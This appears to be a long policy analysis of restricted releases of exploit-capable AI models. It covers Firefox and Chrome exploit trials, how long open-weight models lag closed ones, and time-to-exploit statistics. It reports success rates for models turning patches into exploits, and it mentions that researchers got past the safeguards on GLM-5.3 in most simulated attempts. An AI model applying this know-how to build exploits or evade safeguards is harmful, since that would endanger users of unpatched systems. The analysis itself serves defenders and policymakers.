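Firefox's developers had been looking for such flaws with the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI since February. In that time they issued more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, according to Antipov. The second flaw was still unfixed in October. Months of early access therefore did not remove every flaw a downloadable model could find, though we can't tell from one missed flaw how many the developers caught.

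GLM-5.3 found this flaw again in every attempt that needed it. Repeated runs of one model on nearly the same code are an extreme case, but they suggest that people who search the same program with the same model will find the same flaws more often than the old rediscovery rates of roughly 6% to 22% imply. That strengthens the case for defenders to search first, with a model at least as good as the attackers'.

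### What the failure against Chrome shows

Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in a similar way, and got no comparable result. The $1,000 price therefore applies only to one browser during one period, after a research effort that happened to succeed. An attacker who used the same model and budget on Chrome might have spent all the money without success.

The researchers warn that the failure does not show that Chrome is safe, or even safer than Firefox. An attempt with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The researchers mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters were due in early November. Early benchmark results suggested it might be better at this kind of work.

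The test also doesn't show why the results for Chrome and Firefox differed. Chrome may have stronger defences, or its practice of moving some fixes straight into the current release may have left fewer useful fixes in public view. The difference may also be due to luck, since the model's recent successes against Firefox all relied on a single unpublished flaw. If Mozilla had fixed that flaw in August, the results for the two browsers might have been much more similar.

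### Comparing the designs

| Test | Starting point | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brumley and colleagues, Windows | Both compiled versions | An input that broke a safety rule in the old version only | 5 of 5 components |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox engine | One code change at a time | Reading a secret file from the engine alone | 8 of 18 patches |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows kernel | Both compiled versions and the advisory | Full control, starting from an ordinary account | 8 of 21 patches |
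| Ament and colleagues, full Firefox | The browser and all public code changes | A web page that takes a visitor's file | 6 of 6 versions |

The last column doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is better at this than Mythos Preview, because the studies counted different things. Xiao and colleagues counted patches, most of which yielded no exploit, while Ament and colleagues counted versions of the browser. An attacker who can choose among all the fixes waiting for a release needs only one that works, plus whatever else the attack requires.

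When a release contains many fixes, as early access tends to cause, a weaker model can be nearly as likely as a stronger one to exploit at least one of them. Opus 4.8 exploited two of the 18 Firefox patches, or one in nine. If a release contained five similar fixes and the model's chances of exploiting each were independent, it would have a 45% chance of exploiting at least one. With 20 fixes, the chance would be 91%. At Mythos Preview's rate of eight in 18, the chances would be 95% and almost 100%.

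The real difference is probably larger than this for releases that fix many flaws, because a model's chances of exploiting each flaw are not independent. If Opus 4.8 can exploit only one type of flaw, it will fail on a release that fixes 20 flaws of other types.

### How much the restriction held back

In both of Anthropic's tests, the restricted model, Mythos Preview, produced only three more proofs of concept or crashes than the best public model, Opus 4.8. Most of its advantage came in turning them into exploits. Mythos Preview did this with 57% of its Firefox proofs of concept, compared with 18% for Opus 4.8. On Windows the figures were 44% and zero. Eighteen patches are a small sample, but the Windows results show the same pattern.

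During the first nine weeks of Glasswing, an attacker who relied on Anthropic's public models could therefore have located and triggered most of these flaws, but would have struggled to use them to gain control. If attackers can exploit 11% of patches instead of 44%, total exposure falls by three quarters, provided each fix is counted separately. A delay of two half-lives would give the same benefit, which is 60 days if the half-life is 30 days.

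The same figures change the result of Rescorla's test. In the worst case calculated earlier, with a 30-day half-life and an immediate exploit for every patch, the threshold was 59%. It falls to 26% at Mythos Preview's Firefox rate and to about 7% at Opus 4.8's rate. The case for publishing fixes is therefore much clearer when attackers have only the weaker model.

The benefit of early access shrinks for every device still unpatched when attackers get a stronger model. Anthropic published these results on 8 June, a day before it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers. Open-weight models were also catching up, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent ones four to seven months behind closed models.

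How fast a model builds an exploit matters less than these success rates, at least for slow updaters. Mythos Preview took about an hour to produce its first Firefox exploit, while GLM-5.3 took between 12 hours and two days for a whole attack. Delaying an exploit by two days cuts average exposure from 2.9 days to 1.4 where the half-life is two days, but only from 43.3 days to 41.3 where it is 30 days. A hospital that installs patches once a month therefore gains very little if attackers have to use the slower model.

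Antipov reports that Mozilla has also seen signs that GLM-5.3 can build exploits from some fixes for flaws that stronger models had found. This is the least favourable case for early access, which may have increased the risk from those flaws to people who had not yet updated.

Mozilla nevertheless believes that early access helped, because it let defenders find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Mozilla took part in the early work, so it is judging its own decision, but the argument is sound for a browser that updates itself every week. It would be weaker for the products that most worry Ament and colleagues, such as router firmware and phone operating systems, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

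### Steps of a real attack that nobody tested

An attacker with a working exploit still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Windows exploits also require the attacker to already have access to the computer, for example through a stolen password. In Epoch's test, the attack ended once the page took a file from a test machine. The researchers did not have to persuade anyone to visit the page or keep it online if someone reported it.

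Xiao and colleagues argue that these steps used to matter less because few people had the skill to build the exploit. If models now build it, the remaining steps will limit more attacks. Criminal groups already send phishing messages and break into websites, so a group that lacked only the exploit could now be much more dangerous. An amateur would gain less, unless a model can also help with the other steps. None of the three studies tested this, so they can't show how much restricting the strongest models would slow a complete attack.

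The tests also had no active defenders. In a real attack, security software might notice the repeated crashes that some exploits cause before they work, and a vendor that saw the attack could send out an emergency fix. Attackers have to avoid detection for as long as they want to keep using the exploit.

### Using the same ability for defence

Brumley and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that a vendor could use automatic exploit generation to decide which flaws to fix first. Anthropic's results suggest that a restricted model could also help administrators decide which patches to install first. If a vetted defender found on the first day that eight of 21 patches could be turned into exploits that gave full control, administrators could install those eight first, or bring forward the whole monthly update if they cannot install the fixes separately. Organisations that patch slowly would benefit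 more from this than from a longer list of newly found flaws. But the vendor would have to publish the ranking to reach them all, and attackers could read it too.

A full attack on Firefox normally needs two flaws. Mozilla plans to release fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at different times, so that their patch gaps do not overlap. A public fix would then give an attacker at most one of the two flaws, and the attacker would have to find the other alone.

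Mozilla has not set a date for this change. Its engineer Bobby Holley says it will require coordinating several development processes, and the company does not want the new schedule to delay fixes, because holding back finished ones would leave users open to anyone who already knew about the flaws. The plan would also have done little against the recent attacks in Epoch's test, because GLM-5.3 found the other flaw by itself. The plan will work better if defenders with stronger models find such flaws first.

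## How long a restricted model stays ahead

Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can use a comparable one. For Mythos Preview, the delay was just under five months, if "comparable" means a model anyone can download that builds exploits about as well.

### Counting the months

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by testing a new open-weight model, finding the earlier closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between the two releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks that range in difficulty from novice to expert, each requiring a particular skill, such as analysing a compiled program. The second uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack alone. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would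 take a human expert about 20 hours.

On the narrow tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, came out five months after Opus 4.5 and matched it on the narrow tasks. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

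The new range makes V4-Pro look slightly better than it is. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the best model of its time. AISI gives its cyber ranges less weight because it has few of them. A model may also fail on a cyber range because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill.

Other estimates are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several benchmarks and finds that the model's cyber abilities match those of Opus 4.6, which again implies a four-month lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

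These figures mostly measure the lead of the newest closed model that an open one has matched. When an open model improves a lot at once, it passes several closed models on the same day, and the oldest of them had the longest lead. *How far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, counts every level passed this way, including a gap of about ten months that Kimi K2.5 closed. Kimi K2.5 itself trailed the best closed models by less than that.

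### The head start of 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Glasswing began |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to its partners | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards | 16 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | 63 |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 for download | 70 |
| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for releasing Kimi K3 for download | 111 |
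| About 28 August | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3 for download, after its two-week delay | 143 |
| 3 September | OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra to selected defenders | 149 |
| 4 November | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro for download | 211 |

In September, Anthropic wrote that other models with Mythos Preview's ability to build complete exploits "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In June, the company had expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but the first downloadable one came out less than three months later.

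Epoch's figure agrees with this only if the months are counted back from October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare the best open model on 23 October with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, between late March and late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Mythos Preview's lead would then have lasted beyond the summer.

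Closed models have also improved. After Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest one, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A new head start on flaws that only a model of Astra's class can find or exploit therefore began in September. If open models again take four to seven months to catch up, this head start will end between January and April 2027.

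### Do equal scores mean equal exploits?

ExploitBench is the benchmark closest to the situation attackers face after a patch is published. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and gives the model the vulnerable program and the patch. The model earns partial credit for each stage it reaches toward running an attacker's own code.

| Model | Who could use it in late August | Score | Reported by |
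|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Vetted defenders | 78.0% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Vetted defenders | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, by download | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | The public, with safeguards | 38.1% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, by download | 32% | AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by download | 21.4% | CAISI |

CAISI tested the closed models without their outer safeguards. GLM-5.3 scored within three points of Mythos Preview, but two organisations ran these tests separately, and small differences mean little. Even CAISI's own score for GLM-5.2 rose from 21.4% to 24% between two reports in the same month.

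GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 looks real. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Models that are equally good at finding flaws can differ widely in their ability to exploit them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's results comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the restricted model at the time. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher at finding flaws on CyberGym, with 84.5% to 83.8%, so a lag based on that benchmark would have been zero. But on ExploitGym, in which models had six hours to develop attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

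Scores that give partial credit can hide an even larger difference between models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run an attacker's code on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on 20 of them on average. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) gives those closed models' average score as 76.2%, so the scores alone suggest that Kimi K3 was a little under half as good. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview first did.

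The number of finished exploits is the better guide to users' exposure, because an unfinished one does no harm unless a skilled person completes it. But even finished exploits on a benchmark don't amount to an attack. ExploitBench tests only Chrome's engine, and Ament and colleagues got GLM-5.3 to attack the whole of Firefox but failed to get it to attack the whole of Chrome. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but behind those of the leading closed models.

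### Why general indices show shorter lags

General measures of ability usually show a shorter lag for open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters.

Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, which leaves out Mythos Preview. If an ability appears in a restricted model in April and in a public closed model in June, this comparison dates it to June, so the measured lag omits the restricted model's head start.

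Many general tests have also become too easy to separate strong models. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5% on high-school mathematics problems, but they were 36 points apart on ExploitBench. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that using one set of benchmarks for all models is a mistake.

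Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may add to the difference. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links Kimi K3's weak exploit results to US accusations that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. Public models answer ordinary coding questions but block many requests for exploits, so anyone distilling them would get few examples of exploit work. This explanation is plausible, but the scores do not prove it.

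However, the lag in general capability is sometimes longer than the lag in cyber capability. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall, when it matched GPT-5.2. The model was particularly good at coding, and a developer that concentrates on code can catch up in hacking before it does in other areas.

Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have had no independent cyber test as of early December 2026. Its 64-day lag is probably a poor guide to how well it builds exploits, because Moonshot deliberately left hacking material out of its training.

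### What can end a lead sooner

A rival developer may release a similar model to the public. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Glasswing began and did about as well as Mythos Preview on CAISI's set of difficult hacking puzzles, scoring 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview and only slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. Including it would not have closed the gap in exploit building, so Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with its own public models was not misleading on this point. By late July, four public closed models had completed The Last Ones.

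The leads over these public models also depend on safeguards. If the classifiers on Fable 5 had failed without anyone noticing, the head start would have lasted nine weeks instead of 20. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards on GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same attempts failed against Claude models with safeguards. This result comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but it fits what CAISI had found for GLM-5.2.

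None of the lag estimates accounts for theft. A stolen account would give one group access to the model until the developer closed the account. If the model's parameters were stolen, its lead would end as permanently as it would with an open release.

Attackers can also get more out of a weaker model by letting it use more tokens. Lyptus Research measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million. Since 2024, this measure has doubled about every 5.7 months, so the higher limit was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is longer than the measured lag. Defenders can use more tokens too, but an attacker who has the patch needs only a model good enough to exploit that flaw.

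Open models also make long attempts cheap. AISI estimates that a full run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although repetition doesn't help if the model can never complete a particular step. AISI did not try to tune the open models for its tests, and the consultancy Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that tests understate the risk when they leave out the tools attackers would add.

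### What can lengthen it

Developers of open models can choose not to catch up in hacking. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept general coding skills. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company aims not to release parameters that would push the absolute limit of cyber capability further. Taken literally, this aim would allow Moonshot to match the best closed models but not overtake them. Others can download the model and train it on the missing material. How long the removal delays them depends on how much that training costs, which nobody seems to have measured.

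Governments may also delay open-weight releases. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment, and its effect on open-weight releases would depend on whether officials count general-purpose models that can find vulnerabilities among those tools. In August Axios reported that the US government appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

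### Is the lead long enough?

A lead of 143 days is only slightly longer than the full disclosure period. Under Anthropic's convention for 2026, a vendor that learned of a flaw on 7 April and used all 90 days would have shipped a patch on 6 July. The full technical details would have followed on 20 August, eight days before GLM-5.3 became downloadable. For any flaw reported after 15 April, the same timetable would have put the full details out after the lead ended.

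The date of the patch matters more than the date of the write-up. The vendor that took 90 days to release a patch left its users 53 days to install it before the restricted model's lead ended. If half of the remaining unpatched devices were updated every 30 days, 29% of all devices would still have been vulnerable at that point. Under the 30-day deadline that Anthropic will apply to serious flaws from 2027, users would have 113 days to install the patch, and 7% of devices would still be vulnerable when the lead ended.

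Even fast vendors cannot make up for very slow installation. The next table assumes that defenders find a flaw on the first day of the lead and that the patch comes out two weeks later, the average Anthropic reported for serious flaws. It uses the half-life from the older data on organisations and a rough figure of 35 weeks for the core of Android, and treats both as constant:

| Half-life | Still unpatched after a 4-month lead | After 143 days | After a 7-month lead |
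|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 30 days | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 159 days | 62% | 57% | 42% |
| 35 weeks | 74% | 69% | 57% |

It hardly matters for browsers whether the true lag is four months or seven. It matters more for systems that are patched more slowly, but about half of those devices remain vulnerable with either lag.

Defenders also find flaws throughout a lead, so later fixes leave less time to patch before it ends. If fixes come out evenly over the 143 days and attackers build exploits as soon as the lead ends, a patching half-life of 30 days means the lead cuts average exposure per fix from 43 days to about 13. With a half-life of 159 days, the lead cuts it only from 229 days to 171. Patching 90% of the systems with the longer half-life would take about 17 months, more than twice the longest lag that AISI or Epoch measured for the open models of 2026.

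## Time-to-exploit statistics from real attacks

The calculations so far have assumed that attackers build an exploit as soon as they have a good enough model. Records of real attacks show how soon after a patch attackers strike, and how rarely. The best-known series comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates breaches. Its average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to an estimated −7 days in 2025. This average combines zero-days with N-days, so it is a poor measure of either. The negative figure therefore doesn't show that users no longer have time to install a patch before an attack, or that a head start for defenders could hardly help.

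### What Mandiant counts

For each flaw that attackers are known to have exploited, Mandiant counts the days from the patch's release to the first known attack, so zero-days get negative numbers.

*Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) was the first edition of this time-to-exploit analysis. It covered 60 flaws that attackers had exploited, or that had received an official identifier, between January 2018 and September 2019. Attackers first exploited 42% of them after the patch, and the other 58% were zero-days. The article gives no mean time-to-exploit. A mean of 63 days appears in accounts of later editions, such as SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, which also gives a mean of 44 days for 2020 to early 2021.

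The 2023 edition included 97 zero-days and 41 N-days. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports a mean of five days before or after the patch, down from 32 days in 2021–22. The two most recent figures come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. They must include zero-days, because N-days alone cannot produce a negative mean.

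| Period | Flaws | Zero-days | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 60 | 58% | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | – | About 60% | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 246 | 62% | 32 days |
| 2023 | 138 | 70% | 5 days |
| 2024 | – | – | −1 day |
| 2025 | – | – | −7 days (estimate) |

Time-to-exploit depends on whether the count starts at disclosure or at the patch. In the first edition, patches came out an average of about nine days after disclosure, although 59% came out the same day. Counting from disclosure would therefore have lengthened the mean time-to-exploit by about nine days. SoS-VO says the 2021–22 edition counted from disclosure, but Help Net Security says both that edition and the 2023 edition counted from the patch.

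### How an average becomes negative

Five invented flaws show how this works:

| Flaw | First known attack | Time to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 days before the patch | −90 days |
| B | 10 days before the patch | −10 days |
| C | 1 day before the patch | −1 day |
| D | 21 days after the patch | 21 days |
| E | 45 days after the patch | 45 days |

The mean time-to-exploit is −7 days, the same as Mandiant's for 2025, and the median is −1 day. For the two N-days alone, the mean is 33 days, and users who installed each patch within three weeks avoided both attacks.

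If attackers had started using flaw A 60 days before the patch instead of 90, the mean would have been −1 day, Mandiant's figure for 2024, but nothing would have changed for anyone waiting to install a patch. If attackers had also exploited a sixth flaw, 21 days after its patch, the original mean of −7 days would have risen to about −2, which looks better even though users would have faced one more attack.

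Attacks routinely begin before a patch is released, as Kutscher (2026) concludes in *M-Trends 2026* from the mean time-to-exploit of −7 days. The share of zero-days is better evidence for this than the mean. That share was already above half in 2018–19, so the median was already negative when the mean was 63 days.

Mandiant also records only the first attack on each flaw, so a patch can still prevent later attacks when the time to exploit is negative. For example, at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before its patch in July 2025, and three more used it afterwards, according to Help Net Security. The flaw counts as a zero-day, but administrators who patched at once were still protected from the later groups.

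### The late attacks behind the 63 days

A few very late attacks probably account for most of the original 63-day mean. Metrick and colleagues found that attackers first used 27% of the flaws within a month after the patch. About nine of the 60 flaws were first attacked later than that. If the 63-day mean comes from these 60 flaws, those nine must have averaged more than a year between patch and first attack. One flaw from 2010 was first known to be attacked in 2019. A gap of about nine years would add 55 days to the mean of 60 flaws.

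Later editions could include fewer such cases because they covered flaws disclosed in 2021 and 2022, and then flaws disclosed in 2023. Google announced the 2023 results in October 2024, so none of those flaws could have a time to exploit longer than about 22 months. This shorter window would have lowered the mean even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

Between 2018–19 and 2023, attackers did not become noticeably faster in the first month after a patch. In 2018–19, they first used about 29% of the N-days within a week of the patch and 64% within a month. For 2023, CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* gives 29% within a week and 56% within a month. The difference means little because the earlier sample had just 25 N-days and the later one 41. However, a smaller share of flaws were first attacked long after the patch. In some earlier samples, at least a quarter were first attacked after more than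 six months, compared with two of the 41 N-days from 2023.

### Other ways of measuring speed

VulnCheck, a company that keeps its own list of exploited flaws, reports that attackers had used 28.96% of the known exploited flaws in its 2025 data on or before the day each flaw's public record appeared. Mandiant's figure for 2023 is much higher, at 70%, but the two are compatible because Mandiant counts flaws that were exploited before a patch was released. If a flaw becomes public on Monday, attackers use it on Wednesday and the vendor releases a patch on Friday, it counts toward Mandiant's figure but not VulnCheck's.

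The two companies also learn of attacks in different ways. VulnCheck collects reports from many organisations. In 2025, 118 of them were each the first to report an attack on at least one flaw, according to CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026). CrowdSec, which collects attack data from servers running its software, was one of VulnCheck's new sources that year. Adding a source can change VulnCheck's share even if attackers do nothing differently.

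CrowdSec's own data cover 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. Its servers recorded the first attack within a day of publication for 36% of them, after two to seven days for 27%, after 8 to 30 days for 22%, and later for the remaining 15%. Administrators therefore had at least a week before the first recorded attack for more than a third of these flaws, even in a period when Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit was negative.

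Rapid7, another security company, measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The company's *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026) reports that the median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 days in 2025, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5 days. The means are much higher than the medians because some flaws enter the catalogue long after publication.

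Rapid7's figure also includes the time it takes someone to notice an attack, report it and get the flaw into the catalogue, because flaws are listed after they are attacked. The figure would fall if CISA or the people who report to it worked faster, even if attackers were no faster.

| Source | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | Patch | First known attack | Mean of −7 days |
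| VulnCheck, 2025 | Public record of the flaw | First known attack | 28.96% on or before the start |
| CrowdSec, late 2024 to mid-2026 | Publication | First attack on its servers | 36% within a day |
| Rapid7, 2025 | Publication | Listing by CISA | Median of 5.0 days |

"Publication" can mean the day a flaw is disclosed or the day it enters the US National Vulnerability Database, which many scanning tools rely on. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found that the database entry comes 15 days after disclosure on average. For a flaw with that delay, if a study counted from the database entry, an attack ten days after disclosure would have a time to exploit of −5 days.

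### Did AI cause the fall?

AI does not explain most of the fall in Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit. The mean fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that decrease had occurred by 2023. The language models of 2023 could help a person write code, but they could not work through a long exploit on their own. Anthropic's first partners received Mythos Preview only in April 2026. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

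Rapid7's older data also show that attackers were speeding up before capable AI agents existed. Rapid7 (2023) examined 50 notable flaws and attacks from 2022 and found that attackers had exploited 56% of the flaws within seven days of disclosure. The median time to exploitation was one day. Its comparisons with earlier years imply that the seven-day share was about 50% in 2021 and 30% in 2020.

*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026, and that attacks began an average of three days after disclosure. The share exploited within a week has risen since 2022, but by less than it did between 2020 and 2022. This comparison is only rough because the samples are small and Rapid7 chose them differently.

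Part of the fall in Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit comes from a larger share of zero-days. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes a similar finding by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that attackers first exploited a majority of 2023's most frequently exploited flaws as zero-days, compared with less than half in 2022. SC Media's *Zero days account for most exploited bugs last year* attributes the shift in Mandiant's data both to more zero-day attacks and to better detection of them.

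Attackers have also become better organised in ways that don't require AI. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) reports that spying groups linked to China seem increasingly good at sharing exploits with one another. More of these groups now attack a flaw soon after its disclosure. Companies that sell surveillance tools have given more customers access to zero-days.

A role for AI is more plausible in the 2026 data. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month between January and August, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. Zero-days rose only from eight to 11 a month, despite a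 jump to 22 in August, which leaves about seven N-days a month, up from two or three.

We would expect this pattern if AI had made it easier to turn patches into exploits. Google's researchers say only that it is "possible" that attackers are using AI tools this way (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, since monthly disclosures more than doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Some of the extra disclosures may have come from defenders with early access. We cannot use Google's totals to separate the effect of better tools for attackers from the effect of more published fixes.

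Christiaan Beek, Rapid7's vice president of intelligence, is more sceptical. He told Pogorelec that AI-driven vulnerability discovery has exploded but that the matching rise in attacks "hasn’t materialized". Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked mention AI as a working part of an attack. That figure probably understates the use of AI to build exploits, because an attacker can use a model to study a patch on their own computer without leaving any trace of this on the victim's.

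The shift towards N-days could also make Mandiant's next average look better. Zero-days fell from about 76% of exploited flaws in Google's monthly figures for 2025 to 61% in those for 2026. If the typical timing for each kind of flaw stays the same, the mean will rise, as it did when the sixth flaw was added to the invented set. A higher mean in 2026 could therefore hide a growing number of attacks built on published patches.

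### Attacks that nobody saw, or has seen yet

Metrick and colleagues call their figures conservative because attackers have often exploited a flaw before the first known attack. Also, when a report gives only a month or a quarter, Mandiant assumes the latest plausible date. The true times to exploit are therefore probably shorter than the published ones.

The date of first exploitation can be uncertain by weeks. Charrier and colleagues found that attackers were using a flaw in Oracle's business software by 9 August 2025, weeks before the patch, but also found suspicious activity from 10 July. If that activity was part of the same attack, the time to exploit was 30 days shorter. Evidence of exploitation is hard to find on routers and security appliances because most of them cannot run software that detects intruders. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and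 think the true number was probably higher.

The mean time-to-exploit falls as investigators get better at finding early attacks, even if attackers don't change their behavior. Investigators now count some flaws as zero-days that they would once have counted as N-days, and they find other zero-days that they would once have missed.

Recent figures, by contrast, miss attacks that come long after a patch. Mandiant published its estimate for 2025 in March 2026, only about three months after that December's patches. The Five Eyes agencies found that attackers have the most success with a flaw within two years of its disclosure. Some flaws patched in 2025 will probably have their first known attack in 2026 or 2027, and these long delays will raise the average if Mandiant revises it.

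### Most flaws are never attacked

Most flaws have no known attack, and all of these series leave them out. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports from Google's data that attackers are known to have exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Rapid7 found a rate of 0.8% for flaws rated high or critical in 2025. Both rates will rise somewhat as investigators discover more attacks.

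Rapid7 also reports that the number of exploited flaws rose from seven in 2022 to 146 in 2025. Changes in attackers' behaviour are unlikely to explain all of that increase. Mandiant counted 246 exploited flaws among those disclosed in 2021 and 2022, so Rapid7 probably missed or excluded many in its early years.

Time-to-exploit statistics that count only exploited flaws can make every patch look urgent. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that among exploited flaws with a public proof of concept, attackers struck 91% within 48 hours. But in Mandiant's 2023 data, 72% of the flaws with a public proof of concept or exploit had no known attack. An administrator who sees a new proof of concept doesn't yet know whether attackers will exploit the flaw.

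Mythos Preview built exploits for about four in ten patches in Anthropic's tests, while attackers exploit fewer than one in a hundred serious flaws. Anthropic chose patches for important flaws in widely used software. A real attacker also needs a reason to use an exploit, and many flaws are in obscure products or give an attacker less than a stolen password would.

These low rates strengthen the case for fixing flaws. Rescorla's test favors a fix when the chance that attackers would find the flaw themselves exceeds a threshold. If attackers exploit only 0.8% of patches, the worst-case threshold falls from 59% to about 0.5%. But the chance of attackers finding the flaw also shrinks, because it should cover only flaws they would both find and use. The measured rediscovery rates don't measure how often that happens.

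Flaws found through early access may attract more attacks than the average flaw. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of others. Google attributes much of this difference to researchers using AI agents to search important systems. Attackers used one such flaw, in BeyondTrust's remote access software, within four days of its disclosure. Google's researchers describe confirmed attacks on AI-discovered flaws as an early sign, not an established trend.

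### Why the averages cannot judge staged release

More than half of the first attacks in Mandiant's data came before a patch was published, so a patch could not have revealed those flaws to the attackers. Early access could still help defenders find such flaws, either before anyone exploits them or while attackers are using them.

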